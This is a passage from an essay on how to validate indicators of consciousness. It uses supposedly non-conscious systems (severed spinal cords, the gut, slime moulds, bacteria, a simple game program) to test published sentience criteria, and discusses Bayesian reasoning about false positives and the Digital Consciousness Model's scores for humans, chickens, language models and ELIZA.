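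These are good objections to the claim that the cortex contains thousands of minds, but they are weaker against the claim that the gut or the severed spinal cord is conscious. Both have their own senses and muscles, and cutting an animal's spinal cord actually leaves a part working in isolation. Functionalists also require a rich set of internal states that affect one another, which the gut and cord do seem to lack. That is a better reason to doubt that they are conscious than the fact that they are inside a larger animal.

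### The surgically isolated hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in a child by disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain and leaving it in the skull with its blood supply. This operation, a hemispherotomy, stops seizures from spreading to the other hemisphere, through which the child remains conscious. The isolated hemisphere receives no signals from the senses, except sometimes from the nose, and cannot move anything, so, like the severed cord, it cannot report any experience it might have.

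In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask whether such a hemisphere could have experiences that nothing outside it influences or reveals. They point to people with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that in extreme cases causes complete paralysis and blocks much sensation. Some of these patients have seemed brain-dead but later recalled vivid experiences from that time. An isolated hemisphere cannot recover and describe its experiences, so researchers have to look at its activity.

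Two brain-scanning studies found that isolated hemispheres keep many of their normal networks, including one that is active when people daydream. One team took this as a sign of reduced consciousness, while the other thought it might indicate an island of awareness. The networks are weak evidence of consciousness because they can also persist in coma, under anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, instead recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large rear portion in the other three. The researchers compared recordings from before the operation with others from between seven months and almost three years afterwards. They measured how quickly the signal's power *P* falls as its frequency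 *f* rises:

$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta}$$

If β is −2, power falls to a quarter each time the frequency doubles, and if β is −3, it falls to an eighth. β becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as slow waves come to dominate.

After the operation, β was more negative on the isolated side than on the connected side in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected side looked awake and the isolated side looked deeply asleep. But the isolated cortex lacked sleep spindles (short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus), and its slow waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep.

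Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026), in *I sync, therefore I am*, read the evidence similarly. But people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. In studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, between 12% and 45% of reports described dreams, although in a large survey about 70% of reports from the deepest stage described no experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious with strong slow waves. Scalp recordings may also miss a small region that behaves differently. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex magnetically and measuring the complexity of its response, which can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong.

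This is still far better evidence than anyone has about the gut or a slime mould. Researchers can compare the hemisphere with the same kind of tissue in people who wake up and report what, if anything, they experienced. There is no state in which everyone agrees that a spinal cord is conscious, so nobody knows what its activity would look like if it were.

The comparison also shows that people give little weight to behaviour when they know what a system is made of. The severed cord learns and responds to injury, while the isolated hemisphere does nothing an observer can see. Many people would still worry more about the hemisphere, because it is cortex and once supported a child's experience. They are relying on its structure and history, which are also indicators.

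### Three ways to respond

Someone who finds an indicator of consciousness in a supposedly non-conscious system can still think the system is non-conscious and doubt the indicator instead. This makes sense if she is surer that the system has no experience than that the indicator is valid. The judgment that a system is non-conscious seems safest for my_pain, fairly safe for a bacterium, and least safe for the gut and the severed cord, which have neurons and many connections between them. But if she doubts the indicator, she must also trust it less in a crab or a fish, unless she can name a relevant difference.

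Her reasoning is circular if her judgement that a system is non-conscious depends on what she is trying to prove. For example, if she calls the severed cord non-conscious because it has no brain, she is already using the brain as an indicator, so she cannot cite the cord as proof that having a brain is a better indicator than learning. She can still conclude that if consciousness requires a brain, the kind of learning the cord does is not enough for it.

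A biologist could instead keep the indicator and accept that consciousness is more widespread. Reber's group does this for living things, but the same indicators also appear in programs. Excluding programs requires the further assumption that only living things can feel, which the indicators do not support. This approach is also circular, because a bacterium's behaviour is evidence of consciousness only if the indicators are already valid. And if every organism is conscious, no indicator can help tell conscious organisms from non-conscious ones.

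The remaining choice is to suspend judgement about both. This avoids the circle but leaves researchers without negative controls. It also gives little guidance to an experimenter who has to decide whether a rat with a severed spinal cord needs pain relief below the cut. Even then, anyone who counts a crab's trade-off as evidence of feeling has to count a slime mould's too or explain the difference. This requirement is not circular, because it applies whether or not the slime mould is conscious.

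## Which indicators the cases count against

If we provisionally treat the five systems as non-conscious, we can use them to check a published list of indicators. Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up a careful list for the British government in LSE's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021). They assessed whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, and recommended that animal welfare law protect all of them.

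### The eight criteria

Birch and colleagues revised a list from 1991 that its authors had designed for vertebrates. One of the old criteria asked whether an animal responds to harm so as to limit the damage. They thought this too easy to satisfy, because a person's hand leaves a hot stove before the pain begins. Their own criteria are:

1. The animal has nociceptors. The reviewers give this little weight, since an animal without sentience could easily have them.
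2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions. Otherwise an injury might trigger only a reflex.
4. Drugs or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm in a way that fits pain relief. The 1991 list concentrated on opioids, but invertebrates may rely on other chemicals.
5. It trades harm off against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it weighs them in a common currency. The reviewers want more than a reflex that another stimulus can inhibit, which even sea anemones have.
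6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the harm is.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Habituation and sensitisation are not enough.
8. It values a painkiller when injured. It might learn to give itself the drug, come to prefer a place where the drug is available, or choose the drug over food.

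The reviewers find the last criterion particularly compelling, presumably because an animal that works for a painkiller when it is hurt seems to want relief. They do not treat any single criterion as proof. If they have high confidence that an animal meets seven or eight criteria, they call the evidence of sentience very strong. They call it strong for five or six criteria and substantial for three or four, and they count two as some evidence. Octopuses meet seven and true crabs meet five. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

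### Scoring the five systems

The table uses the criteria as the reviewers worded them, except for criteria 5 and 6. These require behaviour that suggests centralised processing, but the table scores only the behaviour, because the extra requirement would rule out slime moulds and bacteria whatever they did. "Never tested" includes cases where the existing experiments are too weak to show whether a criterion is met. For the Hero, the scores are based on Muehlhauser's description of the program instead of an experiment.

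| Criterion | Isolated spinal cord | Gut | *Physarum* | *E. coli* | MESH: Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Shown | Never tested | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition |
| 3. Pathways to those regions | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition |
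| 4. Response to drugs | Shown | Never tested | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition |
| 5. Trade-offs | Never tested | Never tested | Shown | Shown | Tested and not found |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Shown | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested | Tested and not found |
| 7. Associative learning | Shown | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested | Tested and not found |
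| 8. Valuing a painkiller | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested | Tested and not found |

Sixteen of the 40 entries are exclusions by definition. Criteria 2 and 3 require a brain, and the Hero's "Brain" is not an actual brain. Criteria 1 and 4 require a nervous system. The reviewers chose these requirements because they thought scientists would not widely accept criteria that a system with no central nervous system could meet. Wide acceptance is a sensible aim for advice to a government. But a slime mould cannot then be used to test whether having a brain is a good indicator, because criteria 2 and 3 would exclude slime moulds even if they were conscious.

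Only the Hero has entries marked "tested and not found", because anyone can check what its program does. In the four biological systems, nobody has run a good test of these criteria and obtained a clear negative. Similarly, when Schnell and colleagues updated the review for octopuses and their relatives, they found that criteria were unmet only because positive evidence was lacking, never because they could be confident that the animals failed them.

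The isolated cord meets four criteria, which puts it in the same band as squid and crayfish, for which the reviewers call the evidence substantial. They might object that the cord is only part of an animal, or that the frog's wiping and the rat's leg-holding are too close to reflexes. Without those two behaviours, the cord would still meet two criteria, which on the reviewers' scale means that sentience "should not be ruled out".

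### Which indicators fail and which survive

The cases count most against nociception, habituation, simple memory and feedback, because each occurs in systems thought non-conscious. A severed spinal cord responds to harmful stimuli, slime moulds and *Stentor* habituate, *E. coli* stores a record of its recent past in methyl groups, and two neurons can form a feedback loop. This has little effect on Birch and colleagues' position, since they had already rejected habituation as an indicator and given nociceptors little weight.

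Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, did a similar exercise for research on fish pain. They collected all the responses they could find in severed spinal cords, plants, single cells, people unaware of a stimulus and "decerebrate" animals, which have lost the upper part of the brain but keep the brainstem. They call any such response a red herring, on the grounds that it does not require sentience.

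Evidence from rats and plants weakens criterion 4. Morphine reduces the tail-withdrawal reflex in rats with severed spinal cords. The leaves of the sensitive plant *Mimosa* react less to a lit match after being sprayed with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Drugs can therefore reduce a response to harm by acting on the mechanism that produces it, whether or not there is any pain to relieve.

Criterion 6 also needs to be stricter. Decerebrate rats lick or bite the site of an injury, cry out and try to escape, but they go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. An intact rat may stay still or keep licking. The headless frog also wipes at acid that is still on its skin. Caring for a wound long after the harm has ended is therefore better evidence of consciousness than turning towards the wound. However, decerebrate animals are a less reliable negative control than the spinal cord,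 because some researchers think a brainstem can support experience.

These cases weaken instrumental learning as an indicator, but it still has some value. Nobody has taught the spinal cord an arbitrary new action. Mason and Lavery describe a similar limit in decerebrate rats, which could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, although rats that had lost only the cortex could. None of the biological systems in the table has been shown to do what an animal does when it learns to pull a chain to avoid a shock.

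The cases count more strongly against trade-offs. The reviewers ask for a common currency, and *E. coli* has one in its phosphate-carrying CheY. Excluding the bacterium therefore depends mainly on the requirement that the currency be "evaluative", and the reviewers do not specify how an experimenter could recognise an evaluation. The Hero fails this criterion, but it would pass if a programmer added a penalty for lost health.

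None of the five systems has met criterion 8, but nobody seems to have tested the biological ones for it. An experimenter could let a severed spinal cord control a morphine supply through the position of the leg. Video game characters already break off fights to collect health packs, and a programmer could easily make the pack silence the injury signal instead. Evidence from people also weakens the criterion. Mason and Lavery describe former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. They were not injured and had received instructions, so this is not a counterexample, but it suggests that taking a drug does not always depend on feeling its effects.

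Mason and Lavery also recommend tests of working memory, the ability to hold information briefly and use it. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When they reach for an object there, they open their fingers to the right width, but not if they have to wait two seconds after the object is shown. Trace conditioning is a popular indicator because it also requires holding information across a gap.

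### Trace conditioning

The best-known evidence that trace conditioning needs awareness comes from Robert Clark and Larry Squire. In 1998 they compared it with delay conditioning, in which the tone is still sounding when the puff of air reaches the eye. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* recounts that the patients with hippocampal damage failed at trace conditioning but learned the delay version at the normal rate. Healthy people learned trace conditioning only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff, and Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge. According to *Fishnition*, other researchers then argued that honeybees and fruit flies must be conscious because they are capable of trace conditioning.

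*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains why a gap might make such a difference. When tone and puff overlap, the brain can link two signals that are active together. It needs another way to connect them across a gap, because it cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events at every possible delay. The learner has to pick out the tone from everything else that happened and form something like a hypothesis about it.

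Attention may explain the human results just as well as awareness does. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011), in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, report that among people given a distracting task, only those who can describe the relationship between the stimuli learn it. But people the experimenter has told about the relationship also fail to learn it when distracted, so knowing about it is not enough. Mice also learn less when distracted during the gap between the stimuli.

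Other experiments have found trace conditioning where awareness should be missing. Sleeping people have shown it, as have animals under anaesthesia and animals whose upper brain had been removed. Mason and Lavery describe macaques with damage to the visual cortex that learned to expect juice after a cue in the blind part of their visual field. They allow that one version of trace conditioning, in which the learner has to know how long the gap between the cue and what follows it lasts, may still require awareness.

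Results from patients are harder to interpret. Some people in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, have learned to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air. *Fishnition* treats this as evidence that trace conditioning does not need consciousness. *The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients* cites the same finding as a sign that the patients may be partly conscious. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* adds that the amount of learning predicted recovery well. This fits the second reading, but it would also be expected if learning reflected only how much of the brain still worked. Both readings depend on a prior assumption about whether trace conditioning requires consciousness.

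Researchers also dispute whether delay conditioning requires awareness. Clark and Squire thought that people can learn it without noticing the relationship between the stimuli, but Lovibond and Shanks disagreed, according to *In the Blink of an Eye*. If healthy people need awareness for both delay and trace conditioning, then trace conditioning is not special in requiring it.

None of the five systems has shown trace conditioning, and Grau and Joynes doubt that an isolated cord could do it. But in the 2026 *Stentor* experiments, the strong tap came a second after the weak one, so if the cells did associate the two, a single cell can learn across a gap between stimuli.

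### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka do not rely on trace conditioning alone. Their indicator, unlimited associative learning, combines several abilities:

- The animal can learn about a compound, such as a red square with a certain smell, as distinct from its parts.
- It can do this for compounds and actions that are new to it and that evolution has not prepared it for.
- It can learn across a gap in time.
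- It can build on what it has learned. If a light predicts food and a tone then predicts the light, the animal comes to value the tone. This is called second-order conditioning.
- It can revise the value of something when circumstances change.

Ginsburg and Jablonka chose this package because they think an animal needs most of the machinery of consciousness to learn this way. It has to bind features together, make the result widely available in the brain, and evaluate it in order to pursue goals. Browning and Veit stress that Ginsburg and Jablonka take this learning to show only that the supporting machinery is in place, and do not claim that it is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. An animal might have the machinery but fail the test because it is too young or has lost the ability, so failing is not evidence against consciousness.

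Some parts of the package seem possible with very little brain. Mason and Lavery describe decerebrate cats that slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, then learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped them. Nobody has shown the whole package in such an animal, and a slime mould or a severed cord seems far from having it.

A short program could come much closer. Suppose it keeps a value *V* for each stimulus or combination it has encountered, and updates the value of one event when the next arrives:

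$$V(\text{first}) \leftarrow V(\text{first}) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{first})\,]$$

Here *r* is any reward that comes with the next event, and α controls the speed of learning. A light that has come to predict food might have a value of 1. If the program then receives a tone followed by the light but no food, and α is 0.5, the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.5. This is second-order conditioning, because the tone gains value even though food has never followed it directly. The program can learn across gaps between events by storing the last event until the next one arrives, and it can learn about compound stimuli by keeping a separate entry for each combination.

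Ginsburg and Jablonka would not count this as a false positive, because they apply their indicator only to "evolved extant animals". The restriction is reasonable in principle. Feathers are an excellent sign that a living animal hatched from an egg, even though feather dusters also have feathers. But the restriction also excludes slime moulds, bacteria and programs, so we cannot use them to test the indicator. Support for it has to come from animals, where we face the indicator validity problem again.

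Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that unlimited associative learning clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a few theories. This matters because Birch's approach to animals is meant not to depend on any particular theory.

### Awareness and processing capacity

Some human experiments suggest that instrumental learning requires awareness, yet a severed spinal cord is capable of a form of it. In *Consciousness doesn't do that*, the philosopher Matthias Michel (2026) attributes the human results to the methods used to make people unaware of a picture. Two such methods are masking the picture and binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and one suppresses the other. Both also leave the brain with much less information about the picture, so people may fail to learn because they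 have almost no information to learn from.

Michel calls the missing factor signal strength, meaning how well a perceiver can tell one stimulus from another. Signal strength can fall even if the stimulus stays the same, for instance when someone is distracted. Harder tasks need stronger signals, and trace conditioning is harder than delay conditioning. A distraction that weakens the signal from the tone might therefore prevent only trace conditioning, which would produce the pattern that Clark and Squire attributed to awareness.

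Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux make a broader version of this argument in *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*, which appeared in *Neuron* in May 2026. Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* summarises it:

1. Researchers often study consciousness with masking, binocular rivalry or stimuli that are barely detectable.
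2. These methods change what people experience, but also how much information their brains can process.
3. The indicators and theories that the experiments support may therefore track a general capacity for processing information.
4. Finding such an indicator in an animal, a fetus, a cluster of lab-grown brain cells or an AI system may show only that it has this capacity.

The paper does not conclude that any of these systems lacks experience. It recommends studying conditions in which awareness and capacity do not occur together, such as blindsight.

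Blindsight shows how awareness could be separated from accuracy. Suppose someone has to identify a letter as X or O, and gets 98% right when it is clear but 52% when it is masked, where guessing would give 50%. If they can do another task only with clear letters, either awareness or accuracy could explain why. Some people with blindsight reach 90% while insisting that they see nothing. If they can also do the other task, it does not require awareness. Monkeys with similar brain damage have learned to move their eyes to a hidden target using cues in the blind area, which suggests that this kind of instrumental learning does not require awareness.

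Judging one's own accuracy and overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule have done better in tests of this kind, so Michel thinks they may really be associated with consciousness. Both were tested with a blindsight patient known as GY. In one task, experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that he was right equally often in the sighted and blind parts of his visual field. When he bet on his answers, his bets were a worse guide to his accuracy in the blind part. In another task, he had to report where a stimulus had *not* appeared. In the blind part he did worse than chance, and worse still when the stimulus had more contrast. A weak signal can't explain that, because a stronger one should have helped.

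In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts that researchers should always hold signal strength constant. He compares it to bone length in a study of whether height helps at basketball. Height can change while bone length stays the same, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, but a study that compared only people with equally long bones would remove nearly all the variation in height it meant to study. Signal strength may likewise be part of consciousness. Global workspace theory suggests this, because it links consciousness to making information available for judgements. Using Michel's method would then mean assuming from the start that the theory is false.

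Michel replied on Schwitzgebel's blog that nobody would study consciousness by giving people glasses that blur their vision almost to blindness. Anyone who thinks it wrong to control for signal strength in other experiments has to explain how those experiments differ from this one. He also noted that performance can be weak with awareness and very strong without it. These points seem enough to cast doubt on experiments that reduce people nearly to guessing, but it is less clear that researchers must always match performance exactly.

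Phillips raises a different objection, that people with blindsight do see consciously, but so poorly that they are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, researchers lose their clearest example of a capacity without awareness. But people in masking experiments might be just as reluctant to report faint experiences, in which case some of the conditions that researchers call "unconscious" would involve experience. Indicators based on those experiments would then still be in doubt.

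The simple systems fit Michel's diagnosis well, and he cites the spinal rats himself. Each shock gives the cord a strong, unambiguous signal, which a masked picture does not give a human brain. The Hero's sensors have no noise. If many indicators track the capacity to process clear signals, any system with enough of that capacity for the task should show them, whether or not it is conscious.

The diagnosis does not cover indicators that came from everyday experience instead of experiments, such as tending a wound or weighing pain against reward. Michel criticises these separately, arguing that people notice what they do consciously and miss what they do unconsciously, so they are likely to overestimate what consciousness does. For example, LeDoux attributes freezing in front of a speeding car to an unconscious system for detecting threats, although the fear a person feels seems to cause it.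 Similarly, people who report no mental images remember the angle of a line just as well as others do, although remembering it seems to require picturing it.

Even the two abilities that survived Michel's tests would be easy to program. A few lines of code could bet more when a sensor reading is clearer, or report where a stimulus did not appear. Nobody has tried either task on an isolated spinal cord or a slime mould.

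## How much evidence an indicator still gives

Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* quotes the Tibetan philosopher Gendun Chopel (1903–1951) on an old dispute about plants. Followers of modern science held that trees are sentient because they fold their leaves at night. Traditional Buddhists replied that leather must then be sentient too, because it shrinks near a fire. Chopel was less sure. He noted that some flowers seize insects and suck their blood, and asked whether anyone shown such a flower would dare to contest the claim that plants are sentient.

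If leather feels nothing, it is a false positive, and the folding of leaves doesn't prove anything by itself. But we can't tell from one piece of leather how strong the folding is as evidence.

### What false positives do to the odds

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems are conscious, so any one of them has a 10% chance of being conscious before anyone looks for indicators. Suppose also that 90 of the conscious systems have a certain feature. The table compares the case where the feature is common among the other 900 systems with the case where it is rare.

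| Feature among non-conscious systems | Conscious systems with it | Non-conscious systems with it | Chance that a system with it is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (60%) | 90 | 540 | 90 in 630, or about 14% |
| Rare (5%) | 90 | 45 | 90 in 135, or about 67% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The odds start at 1 to 9. The common feature has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 9. The rare feature has a ratio of 18, which raises them to 2 to 1. The rare feature is therefore strong evidence, even with 45 false positives.

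A single false positive shows that an indicator cannot prove a system is conscious. How much evidence the indicator still gives then depends more on its rate of false positives than on any particular case. The severed spinal cord, the gut, slime moulds, bacteria and short programs give a poor estimate of this rate, because people chose them for doing surprising things and rarely write about the many simple systems that do nothing of interest.

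The false positive rate also depends on which systems we count. Suppose someone adds 9,000 rocks to the 1,000 systems, and no rock has the common feature. Only about 5% of non-conscious systems then have it, and its likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 16.5. But only 1% of all the systems are now conscious, so the chance that a system with the feature is conscious is still 90 in 630, or about 14%. Someone who used the false positive rate from the population with rocks, but the 10% starting point from the population without them, would wrongly put that chance at about 65%.

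### When ten indicators are worth one

A single weak indicator does little, but researchers rarely rely on one. If a system has ten features like the common one, and they are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 6.4$$

This is a probability of about 86.5%. "Independent" here means that having one of the features makes the others no more likely, both among conscious systems and among non-conscious ones. If the ten features always occur together, a researcher who has found one already knows that the other nine are there, so finding them too leaves the probability at 14%.

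*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that relied on the same news agency would be slightly better evidence, but still weaker than reports from two journalists who had each investigated the story.

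Most real indicators probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose ten features all depend on a general capacity to process clear signals, which is roughly what Michel suspects, and that 90% of conscious systems and 60% of non-conscious ones have this capacity. Each feature a researcher finds makes her more confident that the system has the capacity. But even if she were certain of that, the probability that the system is conscious would only rise to 14%, so no number of these features can raise it above that.

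After uncontrollable shocks, the isolated spinal cord seems to show two indicators, one resembling helplessness and the other resembling sensitivity after an injury. If Grau's group is right that both come from over-excited pain circuits, anyone who counts them separately is counting the same evidence twice.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

The most ambitious attempt to combine indicators is the Digital Consciousness Model, which Derek Shiller and others built at Rethink Priorities. It works as follows:

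1. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as being carbon-based, representing itself, or solving a certain type of visual puzzle.
2. The program uses these estimates to mark each indicator at random as present or absent, and repeats this hundreds of times.
3. The indicators raise or lower the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, such as attention or intelligence, often by way of narrower subfeatures.
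4. Thirteen perspectives on consciousness each use the features to update a starting probability of one in six. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.
5. The program averages the 13 results, giving more weight to the perspectives that a small panel of experts found more plausible.

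Shiller and colleagues ran the model on four systems. The language models were leading ones from 2024, now well behind the best.

| System | Who judged the indicators | Median probability | Range across perspectives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Shiller and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.96 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 16 experts, 10 of them in part | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.43 |
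| ELIZA | Shiller and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.03 at most | 0.05 |

The likelihood ratios are approximate. A median of 0.006 for ELIZA implies a ratio nearer 0.03, but either figure is strong evidence against consciousness.

Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the medians as the actual chances of consciousness, because the medians depend heavily on the starting probability. Starting from one in two instead of one in six raises the human median from 0.85 to 0.95. The order of the four systems stays the same whatever common starting probability is used, and Shiller and colleagues tentatively endorse comparing systems this way. The human figure also leaves out our best evidence, which is that we each know from our own case that we are conscious.

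### How hard a test the model has passed

The model gives ELIZA a very low score on every perspective, including those that favour language models. So a large set of indicators can at least distinguish a primitive chatbot from a chicken. But ELIZA is an easy control because it has no body or cells, does not learn, and has little beyond keywords and templates. Its low score does not show that the indicators can distinguish between systems that are more alike.

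Shiller and colleagues also supplied the answers for ELIZA themselves, because they considered those answers uncontroversial. That is fair for questions such as whether ELIZA learns, but it means the same group chose the indicators, set their weights and judged the negative control. In the comments on Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026), *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, Shiller said that the group settled on one in six early on, but would probably have reconsidered if the model had given really implausible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA. This is a sensible way to build a model when nobody can look up the right answers, but it makes a plausible score for ELIZA weaker evidence that the model works, since an implausible score would probably have led to changes.

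A larger worry is that the model treats indicators of the same feature as independent once we know whether the feature is present. Shiller and colleagues call this unrealistic and accept that it risks counting the same evidence twice. They think the effect is limited because related indicators bear on consciousness only through a shared subfeature. The subfeature limits how much evidence those indicators can give together, as the capacity did in the earlier example, but only if the model groups the right indicators. The model also treats the features as independent of each other, although on some theories two features matter only in combination.

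Another simplification makes the results less extreme. The program draws each indicator as present or absent separately, even when two are so closely related that a system would nearly always have both or neither. It is unclear how far these errors cancel out.

A commenter called Oscar objected that current theories of consciousness are too poor to move anyone far from their initial estimate, however the calculation is done. One of the model's developers replied that they could add this scepticism as another perspective, on which every feature gives very weak support. That wouldn't resolve the doubt, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the new perspective.

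*From cacophony to hierarchy* uses the Digital Consciousness Model's indicator weights in a different calculation. It gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat, though a thermostat is an even easier control than ELIZA. For current language models, its results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how users read the evidence and which theories they favour. In August 2026 The Economist used the Digital Consciousness Model for an article on language models, with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version.

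Shiller and colleagues have published no score for a slime mould, a gut or a severed spinal cord, all of which would test the model much harder than ELIZA does. The gut is carbon-based and uses neurotransmitters. Both properties are indicators in the model, and ELIZA has neither. The gut also has many processing loops, which count as evidence under the perspective that gave ELIZA its highest score. If the gut scored close to a chicken, users would have to take the possibility of a conscious gut more seriously or trust the chicken's score less. A score close to ELIZA's would be much better evidence that many indicators together can work where single ones fail.

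### An earlier attempt to include single cells

Rethink Priorities had already used simple organisms as controls in a project on invertebrates. Its *invertebrate sentience table* records 53 features across 18 groups of organisms. Most are animals, and the other three are plants, prokaryotes (which include bacteria) and protists, a loose category of mostly single-celled life in which many biologists place slime moulds. The table does not combine the features into a score.

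In 2019 Waldhorn, Davis and two colleagues on the project published their personal conclusions. Marcus Davis was most surprised that conditioned learning seemed to occur in nearly everything they had examined, including single-celled organisms and the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He concluded that such learning isn't very impressive, and largely disregarded it when considering which animals are sentient. The evidence for some of that learning is less secure than he thought, since researchers still dispute whether single cells can form associations, but his reasoning follows Bayes' rule.

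Daniela Waldhorn also gave little weight to simple associative learning, but kept more demanding forms of learning as indicators, such as learning an unfamiliar action or learning by watching others. This is usually better than discarding a whole category of indicators, since nobody has taught the isolated spinal cord an arbitrary new action.

Davis thought the chance that a plant, protist or prokaryote is sentient was so small that he could not say whether it was one in ten thousand or one in a hundred billion. If the probability that a bacterium is sentient starts at one in a million, an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises it to about one in 55,000. On that view, almost nothing a bacterium did could make it a serious candidate for sentience, and each new ability found in bacteria would be a reason to doubt the indicator. Davis may be right about bacteria, but he needs grounds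 other than the indicators for his confidence.

His colleagues responded differently. Peter Hurford became more confident that a clear line separates honeybees from plants, and less confident that one separates honeybees from chickens. Jason Schukraft declined to give numbers, partly because nobody can check them and partly because readers would remember them and forget the caveats.

### Restricting the comparison class

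Someone who wants to keep an indicator despite the counterexamples can apply it only within a comparison class, a group of systems similar enough for the indicator to mean the same thing in all of them. Ginsburg and Jablonka use unlimited associative learning as an indicator only for evolved animals. For behavioural indicators, a common choice would be animals with brains, which leaves out slime moulds, bacteria and programs.

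Such limits make sense because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out, a likelihood ratio is specific to a population, so one estimated in humans may be wrong for systems with very different bodies and organisation. The paper separates three situations. In the first, the test cannot be carried out on the system, as when someone asks a slime mould to rate its pain, so the result should have a likelihood ratio of one. In the second, the test can be carried out but its result has a rival explanation. The slime mould's habituation to salt is an example, because the salt it absorbs may account for much of the effect. In the third, the test works as it does in humans, so the human figures are a reasonable starting point.

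Restricting an indicator to a class of systems is principled if something about the class explains why the indicator goes with consciousness inside it and might not outside. For example, wound-tending in rats and monkeys may well depend on similar brain processes inherited from a common ancestor, and slime moulds have nothing like those processes. The restriction is ad hoc if the only reason to exclude a system is that it would be an embarrassing counterexample.

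One way to tell is to ask whether the person accepts the consequences of her view. If wound-tending is not evidence of feeling outside animals with brains, its absence there is not evidence against feeling, so she cannot use it to argue that slime moulds feel nothing. She also has to count the false positives within her class. The severed spinal cord is hard to exclude because it belongs to an animal with a brain, shares that animal's ancestry and consists of the same sort of cells. She can exclude it by requiring that the brain produce the behaviour. That seems reasonable, but then much of the evidence comes from the brain rather than the behaviour.

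Block's "meat hypothesis" provides an independent reason for a restriction that excludes the Hero. On this hypothesis, consciousness may depend on the material that carries out the processing, and one possibility is the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in our nerves. Block observes that some animals with electrochemical nervous systems have become candidates for consciousness, while those with purely electrical ones have not. This evidence is thin, because animals with different nervous systems also differ in many other ways. The restriction also does not exclude the gut or the severed cord, since both use the same type of signalling as the brain.

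A supporter of this restriction also has to decide why the material matters. The chemistry might matter in itself, or only because nothing else can do the same job. In the second case, a machine that somehow did the job would count, so the indicator is the job itself, and the material is a clue to whether a system can do it.

Restricting the class can also make an indicator look better than it is. Suppose half of all animals with brains are conscious, and the common feature still occurs in 90% of the conscious ones and 60% of the rest. Finding the feature in an animal raises the probability that it is conscious from 50% to 60%. This is much higher than 14%, but the feature is no better as evidence than before. The probability is higher mainly because it was already 50% for any animal in the class.

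### Asking how a system produces the behaviour

Another defence is to look at how a system produces its behaviour. SciTechDaily's *Could Bees and ChatGPT Be Conscious?*, an article by researchers in the field, argues that this is what matters for consciousness, and recommends indicators based on how a brain or computer processes and combines information. It recalls that the philosopher Susan Schneider once suggested that an AI might well be conscious if it mused convincingly about the metaphysics of consciousness, a standard that a great many machines would now meet.

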